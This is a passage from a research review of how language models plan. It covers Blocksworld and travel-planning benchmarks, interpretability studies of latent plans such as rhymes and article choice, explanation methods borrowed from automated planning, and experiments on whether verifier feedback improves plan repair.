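Some models have since come close to the maximum on PlanBench, though o1-preview had already solved 587 of the benchmark's 600 Blocksworld puzzles, according to *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026). *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on four other PlanBench tasks, two of which disguise a familiar problem by renaming everything in it. Gemini 3 Flash solved between 96.8% and 99.2% of the problems in each task, while GPT-5.4 solved between 7.3% and 49.3%. This gap probably reflects settings such as how long each model reasoned, as well as ability,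 since the older GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360 much harder problems used by Corrêa and colleagues.

Progress on TravelPlanner is harder to judge because researchers have run it in different ways. Many now use the version in which the model must search for flights and hotels with tools. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (*Planner-R1*, 2025) measured GPT-5 in this version and trained Qwen3-32B on it with reinforcement learning. Wu, Sun and colleagues (*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, 2026) did the same with a smaller Qwen model and report that Kimi-K2.5, a leading open model, scored below 15%. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (*State-Centric Decision Process*, 2026) had GPT-4o turn each requirement into a separate condition and check them one by one.

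| Model | Setup | Plans meeting every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | information supplied | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned (2024) | information supplied | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | search with tools | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, reinforcement learning (2025) | search with tools | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning only (2026) | search with tools | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (2026) | search with tools | 62.8% |
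| GPT-4o, separate checks (2026) | options filtered in advance | 65.6% |

The last score comes from Jeong and colleagues' system, which removed options that broke a constraint before GPT-4o chose among the rest. It therefore shows that a program can enforce constraints for a model, not that the model follows them.

These scores show that a small model with suitable training can beat much larger general-purpose models at this task, though none of them comes from the strongest models of late 2026.

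### Whether the diagnosis still holds

Xie and colleagues' claim that models neglect written rules no longer fits the best planners. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their problems with a random string, so a model could no longer guess the rules from words such as "stack". Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, compared with 245 under the normal names. In four of the eight domains, its chain of thought showed that it had recognised the disguised problem, so memory may have helped there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved 134 problems with random names and 141 with normal ones, which it could hardly have done without using the rules in the prompt.

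The same models can also write valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for a problem about controlling lifts. This means they don't reliably lose track of the goal after a few moves. But long plans are often repetitive, so their length alone doesn't show how well a model would keep track of a goal that required constant attention.

Weaker models still often break rules. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested four models, including the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, in five domains. The best combination of model and prompting strategy solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When the models acted one step at a time and an illegal action ended the attempt, the best solved 40%, and most failures were illegal actions. The models could have inspected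 the current state before each action but mostly didn't. Many of these failures may therefore come from not knowing the state rather than overlooking a rule, and a count of illegal actions can't distinguish the two.

In travel planning, GPT-5 met all the hard constraints in 71.1% of its plans but all the commonsense rules in only 23.4%. This partly reverses the pattern found by Xie and colleagues, in which hard constraints were the more persistent problem after fine-tuning. The different setups may explain some of the reversal, because a model that searches with tools has more opportunities to break a commonsense rule.

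Reinforcement learning also improved compliance with hard constraints, which Xie and colleagues' fine-tuning had barely changed. Wu and colleagues rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model for each requirement it met, and the share of its plans that met all the hard constraints rose from 31.3% after fine-tuning to 66.5% after reinforcement learning. Models can therefore learn to meet hard constraints, and the shortcuts that Xie and colleagues observed probably came from imitating a few examples. Wu and colleagues achieved this improvement without measuring which parts of the prompt influenced the plan.

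Xie and colleagues' finding that models had trouble matching each requirement to a specific choice may have lasted better, since newer results show a similar weakness. *Trip+* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on dates, hotels, party size and budget, but between 0.81 and 0.84 on requirements for restaurants, transport and attractions. In *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also blame failures on models having to consider every constraint at every step. Their method plans transport, meals, attractions and accommodation separately and then checks shared limits such as the budget, which improved on the previous best TravelPlanner result by 6.67%.

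These newer studies count errors but don't measure attribution, so they can't confirm the cause that Xie and colleagues proposed. Repeating the attribution study on a current model would require the model's token probabilities, which Xie and colleagues couldn't get for OpenAI's models even in 2024. The new study would also have to include influence that passes through the chain of thought, because a reasoning model may copy the budget there and then rely on the copy.

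## Plans a model forms without writing them down

A program can check a written plan move by move, but a model might also settle on something it will write later and lead up to it without stating the intention. If researchers could read such a latent plan, they might find a fault in it before the first wrong move appeared. Men and colleagues' probe, which could often predict a Blocksworld choice five moves early, is some evidence that this may be possible. However, it is hard to tell a plan apart from text that is merely predictable.

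### Why a successful probe does not prove a plan

A model that can only recite the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 writes 4 because 4 follows 2, even if a probe can already decode the coming 8. Hanna and Ameisen define two causal conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to write a particular word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit.

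A model can meet the first condition without the second. After reading "The capital of Texas", it may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin". But the model would probably write "is" next with or without that representation, so it isn't choosing the word before the answer to prepare for it.

Hanna and Ameisen also repeated a probing experiment from *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025). They asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of four animals would appear. For Llama-3-8B, the probe had an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced that token's activations, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original one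 usually stayed. This is good evidence against a plan stored at that token, but it doesn't rule out one spread over the prompt, because the rest of the story was unchanged and could still have led the model to the original animal.

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the looser standard, by which a model plans a paragraph if the paragraph's content can be decoded before the model writes it. They took the activations of Llama 3.2 3B at the break before a paragraph and tried to reconstruct the paragraph from them. One method inserted the activations into a copy of the model with an empty prompt and let the copy write. The other used a linear map to turn the activations into a summary vector, which a separate decoder converted into text. They scored each reconstruction by its similarity to the real paragraph.

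| What the reconstruction used | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Activations, inserted into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations, through the linear map | 0.55 |
| The whole preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations were therefore about as informative as the first five tokens. Decoded outlines of whole documents were much worse. They often had the general subject right but lacked most of the details. In Gemma 2 9B, the topic of the next paragraph was barely detectable until the paragraph break. The prompts also listed the topics to cover, so some of what Pochinkov and colleagues decoded may be the instructions rather than a plan. They leave open whether the model uses the information.

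### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The Anthropic researchers who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also found the first strong causal evidence of latent planning in a language model. When they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In their attribution graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

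When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line also dropped the comparison with "like", so the features had influenced the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The researchers also inserted features for an unrelated word, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model sometimes doesn't plan or because their tools missed the features.

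Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Claude's weights are private. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as a few persuasive examples from one closed model. Later researchers therefore studied open models.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen first studied a much shorter plan. They gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences to complete, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should end with "an accountant". Of the 458 nouns they used, 353 take "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore scored "a" and "an" separately.

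All five models did well when the correct article was "a". The two smallest never wrote "an", those with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes did, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The smaller models could usually supply the right noun when given the correct article. On a similar test with "is" and "are", small models did the subtraction correctly but wrote "there are 1 dog". They could usually work out the later word but often failed to use it to choose the earlier one.

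Using transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that were active at "is" and represented the coming noun. They made two changes:

1. Where a model had chosen the right article, they set these features to zero.
2. Where it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied the features by five.

Switching the features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely, with slightly larger gains in larger models. Neither change had much effect when the noun took "a", probably because the models write "a" by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

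The "accountant" feature might have worked simply by resembling the output direction for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features, including some that raise the probability of "a" or "an", as backward planning requires.

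The middle-sized models had many active planning features when they got "an" right and far fewer when they got it wrong. The 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases. The middle-sized models' errors seem to come at least partly from failing to activate the plan, so strengthening the planning features is a reasonable fix.

The mechanism doesn't extend to every kind of grammatical agreement. In Spanish, where the choice was between "el" and "la", the models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, where the noun determines the measure word, swapping the planning features of two sentences produced the expected new measure word 20% to 52% of the time, depending on the case, but this test used only ten sentences.

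### Why the couplets gave a different result

Qwen-3 can also write couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme for about 60% of the first lines that Hanna and Ameisen gave it. But it seems to work out the rhyme mostly near the end of the second line. There, features that detect an approaching line ending direct attention back to the end of the first line, and features for the rhyming sound then become active.

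To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplified those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme often changed too. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the changed one, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both, so the changed words had done little to make it fit.

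Larger models did show signs of planning over two or three words, in phrases such as "in the night". Amplifying features of this kind in ordinary stories sometimes led the models to build a suitable phrase, such as "a recurring dream". Only about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs contained the target word, made sense and adapted the words before it to fit.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn and that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage it. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the "an" anyway, and the model can go on to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan because it makes a model continue from its own mistakes, but they did not test this.

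Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. For each pair of rhyming sounds, they computed a steering vector from the difference in average activations at the end of the first line. Adding the vector at that position alone usually changed the rhyme. They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what remained. For example, they gave it "And stood for years, enduring every" without the preceding line, which ended in "brick". All the models produced the original rhyming sound more often than chance, and when the second line had been written under steering, they produced the new sound at similar rates. In a second experiment, steering at the end of a question towards a noun such as "heart" instead of "eye" also shifted the article from "an" to "a".

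The two tests require different amounts of preparation. Maar and colleagues count any tendency above chance, which a single well-chosen adjective near the end of the line could create. A shared topic could also contribute, since a first line about darkness makes "light" and "night" more likely even if the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen test whether the changed line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does. Their test could miss some planning, because their automatic search found only a moderate share of the rhyme features. Taken together, the results suggest that these models probably prepare for a rhyme over the last few words and rarely over the whole line.

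### Information at the line break that most models don't use

In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui compared probes with activation patching on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. At the line break, their probes could predict a rhyming word that was on average eight tokens away, and the signal was stronger in larger models. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than one based only on how common each word was.

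They then copied activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, such as one whose first line ended in "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the completion used the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the activations at one position in every layer.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
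| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the rhyme information at the line break. Around layer 30, five of its attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the break, and the model then relies on that copy. The other 13 relied on the rhyming word itself, even though probes could read the rhyme at the break in many of them. The problem seen with the number sequence therefore also occurs in real models.

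The experiment used only five pairs of prompts with 20 completions for each, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be sampling error. The experiment measured only whether the rhyme changes, so it can't show backward planning. The high numbers for the last word are also ambiguous, because replacing the activations at "fright" may alter a plan, or it may only make the model read a different word there when it picks a rhyme. Maar and colleagues' steering at the last word has the same weakness.

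### Plans in computer code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning by a model as it wrote Python programs. They searched for sparse autoencoder features that pointed towards a later token, and suppressed them before the model wrote that token. They called a feature a planning feature if suppressing it changed the next token and at least one token in between, and removed the later token from the program.

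In one task, Gemma-2-2B had to sort a list of pairs by their second value. Python counts from 0, so the second value has index 1, and the program needs an extra instruction containing that number. Features representing the 1 were already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the instruction. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

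Of 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved, the method classified 13 as involving planning and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. The same model showed no planning when it completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", since the "habit" features mattered only at the final word.

### What each definition counts

| Work | What counts as planning | Result |
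|---|---|---|
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Later content can be decoded | Some planning of the next paragraph |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing activations at a position redirects the rhyme | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature removes a later token and changes earlier ones | In some programs, but not in the couplet |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the target, and the words before it favour that target | In all 23 models |
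| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes a later word and makes the earlier words fit it | For "an", but seldom in couplets |

The disagreements are therefore mostly about what "planning" means. A developer who wants a warning of what a model is about to write may need only decodable information. The causal definitions matter more for repair, because changing information that the model doesn't use can't improve its output. Even Nainani and colleagues' causal test doesn't establish that the model chose earlier tokens to prepare for a later one. Suppressing a feature could instead lead the model to write different text in which the later token doesn't fit.

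### From one word to twenty actions

The clearest improvement so far is the higher probability of "an". Hanna and Ameisen used the correct noun to choose which features to strengthen, but a developer would not normally have that noun. They also strengthened features only where the model had failed, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct articles the same change would make wrong.

Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, the model had to compute the tetrahedral number $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Features for the 2 in this formula were active, but so were features for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model chose the correct plan over the competing one and wrote a working program.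 This is a single case, though, and the researchers knew which plan was wrong.

Other evidence suggests that latent plans are short. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a graph in which several equally long branches lead out from a centre. The model had to name the first node on the branch that ends at a given target, without writing anything else, so it had to trace the whole branch internally. A tiny transformer learned to do this for branches of three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B did it for five. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, managed seven steps with its reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt. These limits are generous because any performance detectably above guessing counted as success.

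Models trained on five-step branches could handle up to eight steps, while models trained directly on six or more did no better than guessing. The models therefore found it harder to discover the method than to apply it. The paper cites earlier work in which small transformers reached at least 15 steps after training on a mix of short and long problems, without any explainability method. Models trained to write the steps out solved 20-step branches after only 20 training updates.

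Written reasoning doesn't seem to follow a detailed latent plan either. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes along whole chains of thought on 12 tasks. When a model had to work out whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times, the probe predicted the answer no better than chance until the last count, when its accuracy rose above 90%. On easier tasks, the probes found a rough signal of the answer early on. But a person can plan to count every digit without knowing the total, so failing to decode the answer doesn't show that the model had no plan for reaching it.

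None of these studies links planning a word a few tokens ahead to planning twenty actions. Blocksworld would be a good place to look for a link, because a conventional planner can measure preparation exactly there, which nobody can do for a line of verse. Researchers would need an open model that solves some long puzzles without a chain of thought. They would look for the model's representation of an arrangement of blocks that it reaches midway through its solution and that the prompt doesn't mention. Before the first move, they would replace this representation with that of a different arrangement, taken from another puzzle, and let the model write its plan.

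Forward planning would mean that the plan now passes through the new arrangement. For backward planning, let $L(s)$ be the smallest number of moves from state $s$ to that arrangement. With $s_k$ for the state after $k$ moves of the original plan and $s'_k$ for the state after $k$ moves of the altered one, the preparation is

$$B_k = L(s_k) - L(s'_k)$$

In the three-block puzzle, suppose the new arrangement has B on C and C still on A. The original plan begins by unstacking C, which leaves three moves to reach the new arrangement: putting C back on A, picking up B and stacking B on C. If the altered plan begins by picking up B, only one move remains, so $B_1 = 3 - 1 = 2$. Any plan that reaches the new arrangement must eventually get closer to it, so the informative result is how early $B_k$ becomes positive. Repeating the test with arrangements two, five, ten and twenty moves away would show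 how far ahead the model prepares. Random replacements would serve as one control. Another would be to block later attention to the goal, since a model that keeps attending to it might override the change, much as most of Ma and Rui's models went back to the rhyming word.

A second stage would test whether strengthening a representation improves the model's plans. The researchers would train a detector on solved puzzles to choose which representation to strengthen, without access to the solution, and apply it to new puzzles that the model solves only some of the time. A plan checker would count the plans repaired and the plans spoiled. The comparison should include strengthening random features, giving the model a second attempt with the same amount of computation, and prompting it to write its intermediate goals first. The graph experiments suggest that the written goals would be hard to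 beat. If they worked better, reading latent plans might still help to show why a plan failed, but it would be better to repair the plan through the written text.

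## Borrowing explanation methods from automated planning

A language model needs an explanation of what is wrong with a plan to repair it through its text. Researchers who build conventional planners have studied such explanations for years. They have the advantage that a conventional planner works from an action model, an explicit list of actions with their preconditions and effects. Anyone can change one item in the list, run the planner again and compare the plans.

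In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) list six questions a user might ask, including why the planner chose an action, why it can't do something and why it has to replan. They warn against answers that state the obvious, such as saying that an action brought the planner closer to the goal.

### Forcing the alternative

Someone who asks why a planner chose an action often has another action in mind. To produce a contrastive explanation, Fox and colleagues propose to:

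1. run the original plan up to the disputed point
2. carry out the person's action instead
3. have the planner find a new plan from the resulting state
4. compare the two plans by a measure the person cares about, such as length or cost.

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes a program that turns such a question into a modified planning problem and gives it to an existing planner, which therefore needs no changes.

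In the three-block puzzle, C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The planner starts by unstacking C and needs six moves. Suppose someone asks why it didn't pick up B first. The shortest plan that starts that way puts B back down and then makes the original six moves, for a total of eight.

This answer is correct but not very informative, because the planner just undoes the person's move. Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding the planner to return to the state where the person intervened. In this puzzle, that leaves no plan, because the only legal move besides putting B down is to stack it on C, and the only legal move after that is to take it off again. The better explanation is therefore that any plan that starts by picking up B must put it back on the table before making progress.

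### Correcting a mistaken belief

Comparing plans doesn't help much if the person has the rules wrong. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that must tuck in its arm before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step to someone who doesn't know this, and the explanation they need is that a tucked arm is a precondition for moving.

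Model reconciliation searches for the smallest correction of this kind. Let $M^H$ be the person's action model and $\pi^*$ the planner's best plan. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of a plan under model $M$, and $C^*_M$ is the cost of the cheapest plan under that model. The search looks for a corrected model $\hat{M}$ that satisfies

$$C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}}$$

and differs from $M^H$ in as few items as possible. Every correction has to agree with the planner's own model, so the method can't justify a plan by teaching the person something false.

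Suppose someone believes that the hand can pick up a block from under another one. They would expect a four-move plan to work: pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, stack it on B. The planner's six-move plan therefore seems two moves too long. The smallest correction to their belief is that a block must be clear before the hand can pick it up. Under that rule, the shortest plan takes six moves.

The person might also believe that the hand can unstack a block that has another block on top. That is false too, but it doesn't allow any plan shorter than six moves, so the explanation can leave it out.

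### Explaining why no plan exists

A planner can prove that a task has no valid plan by searching every possibility, but a record of the search would explain little to a person. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, instead explain the failure by identifying a necessary subgoal that the planner can't reach. They first simplify the problem by ignoring some of its facts until it becomes solvable. They then find the subgoals that every solution to the simplified problem must achieve, restore enough of the ignored facts to make the problem impossible again, and report the first subgoal that can no longer be reached.

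Suppose the hand can lift only loose blocks, and C is glued to A. If the method ignores the glue, the puzzle becomes the ordinary one, and in every solution the hand has to hold C, clear A and then hold A. With the glue, the hand can never hold C, so the method should report holding C as the unreachable subgoal.

Other researchers look for a change that would make the task possible. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes "excuses", which are changes to the initial facts that would allow a solution. Here, the excuse would be starting with C loose.

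### What a language model lacks

Researchers could use model reconciliation to repair a language model's plans by putting the language model in the place of the mistaken person and treating the plan checker's rules as the correct model. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the person's action model is already known, but a language model has no list of preconditions to inspect. Researchers would have to infer its action model, for example by presenting many arrangements of blocks and recording which moves the language model makes or rejects.

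The rules that fit a model's activations may differ from the rules that fit its behaviour, which is what a repair has to change. Emami and colleagues could tell from their models' activations whether a move was legal, even when the models went on to write illegal moves. A model may also follow rules inconsistently, for example by satisfying a precondition in small puzzles but violating it in large ones.

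Correct rules may also not be enough to produce a good plan. Model reconciliation assumes that a person with the right beliefs can work out the best plan. The models that Emami and colleagues trained on random moves don't meet this assumption, since they often wrote legal moves on larger puzzles without reaching the goal.

Contrastive explanations need an alternative to compare against, which the person asking normally supplies. An automatic system would have to choose one. At the start of the three-block puzzle there is only one other legal move, but with 100 separate blocks on a table there are 100 legal moves. Moves to which the language model assigned high probability are likely the most useful to test. The system then has to replan from each alternative. If the language model does the replanning, a bad continuation can make a good alternative look bad, so the comparison would need several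 continuations or a conventional planner.

A conventional planner with a correct action model can usually solve a planning problem without a language model. Borrowed explanations are therefore most useful for training a language model to plan where no planner is available, or for tasks that formal rules cover only partly, such as planning a trip, where a program can check the budget but not whether the traveller would enjoy it.

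The last requirement is a sound validator, which never approves an invalid plan. Language models were poor substitutes in 2023. When GPT-4 checked its own Blocksworld plans in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), it approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Newer models are much better at finding mistakes, but they still aren't guaranteed to catch every one. Conventional planning already has a suitable validator, VAL, which also reports unmet preconditions.

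### Language models with external critics

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed LLM-Modulo, the best-known way to combine a language model with such tools. The language model generates a plan, and a set of external critics checks it. For example, one critic might check preconditions and another a deadline. If the plan fails any check, the model receives the criticism and tries again. When the critics are sound, every plan that passes is correct in the respects they check, but the model is not guaranteed to generate such a plan.

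The title's claim that language models can't plan is out of date. Kambhampati and colleagues based it partly on tests in which about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved more problems than the best conventional planner in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. The design doesn't depend on that claim, and it helped a stronger model too. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98.2% of Blocksworld problems with plans of 20 or more moves when it could try again with a verifier, and it stopped improving within seven rounds. On calendar scheduling, the small model GPT-4o-mini reached 97% with a verifier and up to 50 rounds, for a total of $2.48. The reasoning model o1-mini reached 94% without a verifier, for $2.70.

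These results show that checking plans and trying again works well. They don't show whether the model benefits from hearing why a plan failed.

### How much the reason adds to the verdict

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this with GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and in graph colouring it has to give connected points different colours. The other two domains are Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same problem with its actions and facts renamed, so that picking up a block might become "attack".

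After each failure, a sound verifier gave the model one of three kinds of feedback: only that its answer was wrong, that plus the first error, or that plus every error. The model had up to 15 rounds and had access to all its earlier attempts. In another condition, the researchers repeated the original prompt, with no record of past failures, until the verifier accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

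| Domain | One attempt | Verdict only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

In three of the four domains, the reasons added almost nothing, and 25 fresh attempts did better than any kind of feedback. Fresh attempts also take less computation, because the prompt doesn't grow. If each failed answer and its criticism were as long as the original prompt, the model would process eight times as much text in 15 rounds of feedback as in 15 fresh attempts. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Anyone who credits an explanation with an improvement therefore has to show that the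 explanation beats simple retries.

The Blocksworld results don't fit that conclusion. Naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, far too large a difference to be chance. That increase accounts for more than half of the total gain over one attempt. Valmeekam and colleagues earlier found a smaller gap, from 74% to 86%, on 50 puzzles.

If GPT-4 had a 40% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt, it would solve nearly all of them in 15 fresh attempts. It solved only 68%, so it must have failed some puzzles almost every time. Naming its first error helped it solve at least some of those.

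One likely explanation is that a Blocksworld error shows the model how to fix its plan. If the hand can't pick up A because C is on top of it, the model should first remove C. In Game of 24, a model that learns its expression equals 12 instead of 24 gets little help in deciding which numbers to combine differently. The same kind of error report probably failed in Mystery Blocksworld because GPT-4 could barely use the renamed rules.

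### Tests on newer models

The best recent test is in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where language models planned missions for groups of machines such as trucks, robot arms and drones. A checker looked for contradictions between each plan and its formal constraints, and another program then tried to find movements that would carry out the plan. In one condition, the model received detailed reports of what had failed, while in another it was told only that an error had occurred. The table shows the percentage of runs that met the original request, both across all seven scenarios and for one with trucks and a robot arm.

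| Model | All scenarios: error only | All scenarios: detailed | Trucks: error only | Trucks: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.6 | 87.9 | 30 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.0 | 76.4 | 25 | 50 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 58.6 | 81.4 | 0 | 95 |

Each overall figure comes from 140 runs, so the advantage of detailed reports is well supported for GPT-5 and Qwen and somewhat less certain for DeepSeek.

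The paper's main example shows why the details matter. Two trucks have to cross an area at the same time, stay at least a metre apart and arrive within 20 seconds. The model first sent them along straight lines that met in the middle. After a report of the collision, it gave one truck a detour of about 37 metres, which was too long to finish in time at one metre per second. After a second report, it produced two 20-metre routes in which the trucks used the same stretch of road at different times. Without the reports, the model would have had to simulate the movements itself to find these faults.

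Detailed reports didn't always help. GPT-5 succeeded in 95% of runs on one set of household tasks with either kind of feedback, and DeepSeek did slightly worse with detailed reports in two scenarios. A report can also lead to the wrong repair. After some collision warnings, the models sent the trucks one after the other, which was safe but ignored the instruction to move them in parallel. The control program accepted these plans, so only a check against the original request revealed the mistake.

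Dai and colleagues allowed at most two rounds of replanning after the first plan, far fewer attempts than Stechly and colleagues allowed. They also didn't test fresh attempts without the record of failure. Their results are strong evidence that reasons help when attempts are limited, but a larger number of simple retries might have closed part of the gap.

#### Which part of the feedback helps

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) separates the parts of an error report. The experiment used two older open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 50 short text-based games in which a player moves between rooms and handles objects. Each model had four attempts to write a working list of commands.

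When the feedback was the game's ordinary error message, which already gave the number of the failed command, Qwen won 28% of the games and Llama 16%. Stating the location and the failed command explicitly raised these rates to only 36% and 18%. Also listing up to 12 commands that would have been legal at that point raised them to 72% and 58%. The format made little difference, since ordinary sentences with the same information worked almost as well.

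More attempts didn't make up for the missing information. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won four with the ordinary message, whether it had four attempts or eight. With the full feedback, it won 11 games with four attempts and 12 with eight. The models usually chose the most probable token at every step, which makes retries less varied, but the full feedback kept its large advantage when Ray and Goyal allowed some randomness for Qwen.

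The list of legal commands resembles half of a contrastive explanation, because it names the alternatives without showing where each one leads. It may also have worked for the simpler reason that it contained information about the room's contents that the model lacked when it wrote the plan. In one game, for example, the model tried to open a chest that was already open, and the list included taking a spork from that chest.

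### Training on preconditions

Feedback could also teach a model to avoid the mistakes in the first place. Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, trained models to check preconditions explicitly, using problems in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. In PDDL, the rule for picking up a block looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
 :parameters (?x)
 :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?x)
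                    (hand-empty))
 :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (on-table ?x))
              (not (clear ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

PDDL-Instruct first trains the model on correct and incorrect plans, with explanations of why each one works or fails. The model then writes its own plans as a chain of states and actions, and the plan validator VAL checks every transition. If the model picks up block A while block C is on top of it, VAL can return either just that the step is invalid or the unmet precondition, that A must be clear. Training uses this feedback to improve the individual steps first and then the whole plan. During testing, the model receives no feedback.

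The table shows the percentage of 100 test problems that Llama-3-8B solved in Blocksworld, its renamed version and the delivery problem Logistics.

| Domain | Before training | Explained examples only | Added verdicts | Added reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 89 | 94 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 1 | 32 | 49 | 64 |
| Logistics | 11 | 23 | 72 | 79 |

Feedback with VAL's reasons beat a verdict alone by 5 to 15 points, and the same was true for GPT-4 in all three domains. The differences are modest for 100 problems, but they are consistent, which suggests that the reasons help. Most of the improvement came before the reasons were added, which agrees with Stechly and colleagues.

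It is less clear how much the explained examples contributed, because the experiment did not include a model trained on the same plans without explanations. Emami and colleagues' models learned to solve nearly all small Blocksworld puzzles from plans alone. Explanations might still let a model learn from fewer examples or handle unfamiliar domains, but the three domains in this test provide little evidence about either.

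Verma and colleagues also suggest that VAL's checks protect against unfaithful reasoning. The checks ensure that any step that passes is valid, but a model could still choose a move for some other reason and then write a valid justification for it.

### When detailed reasons should help

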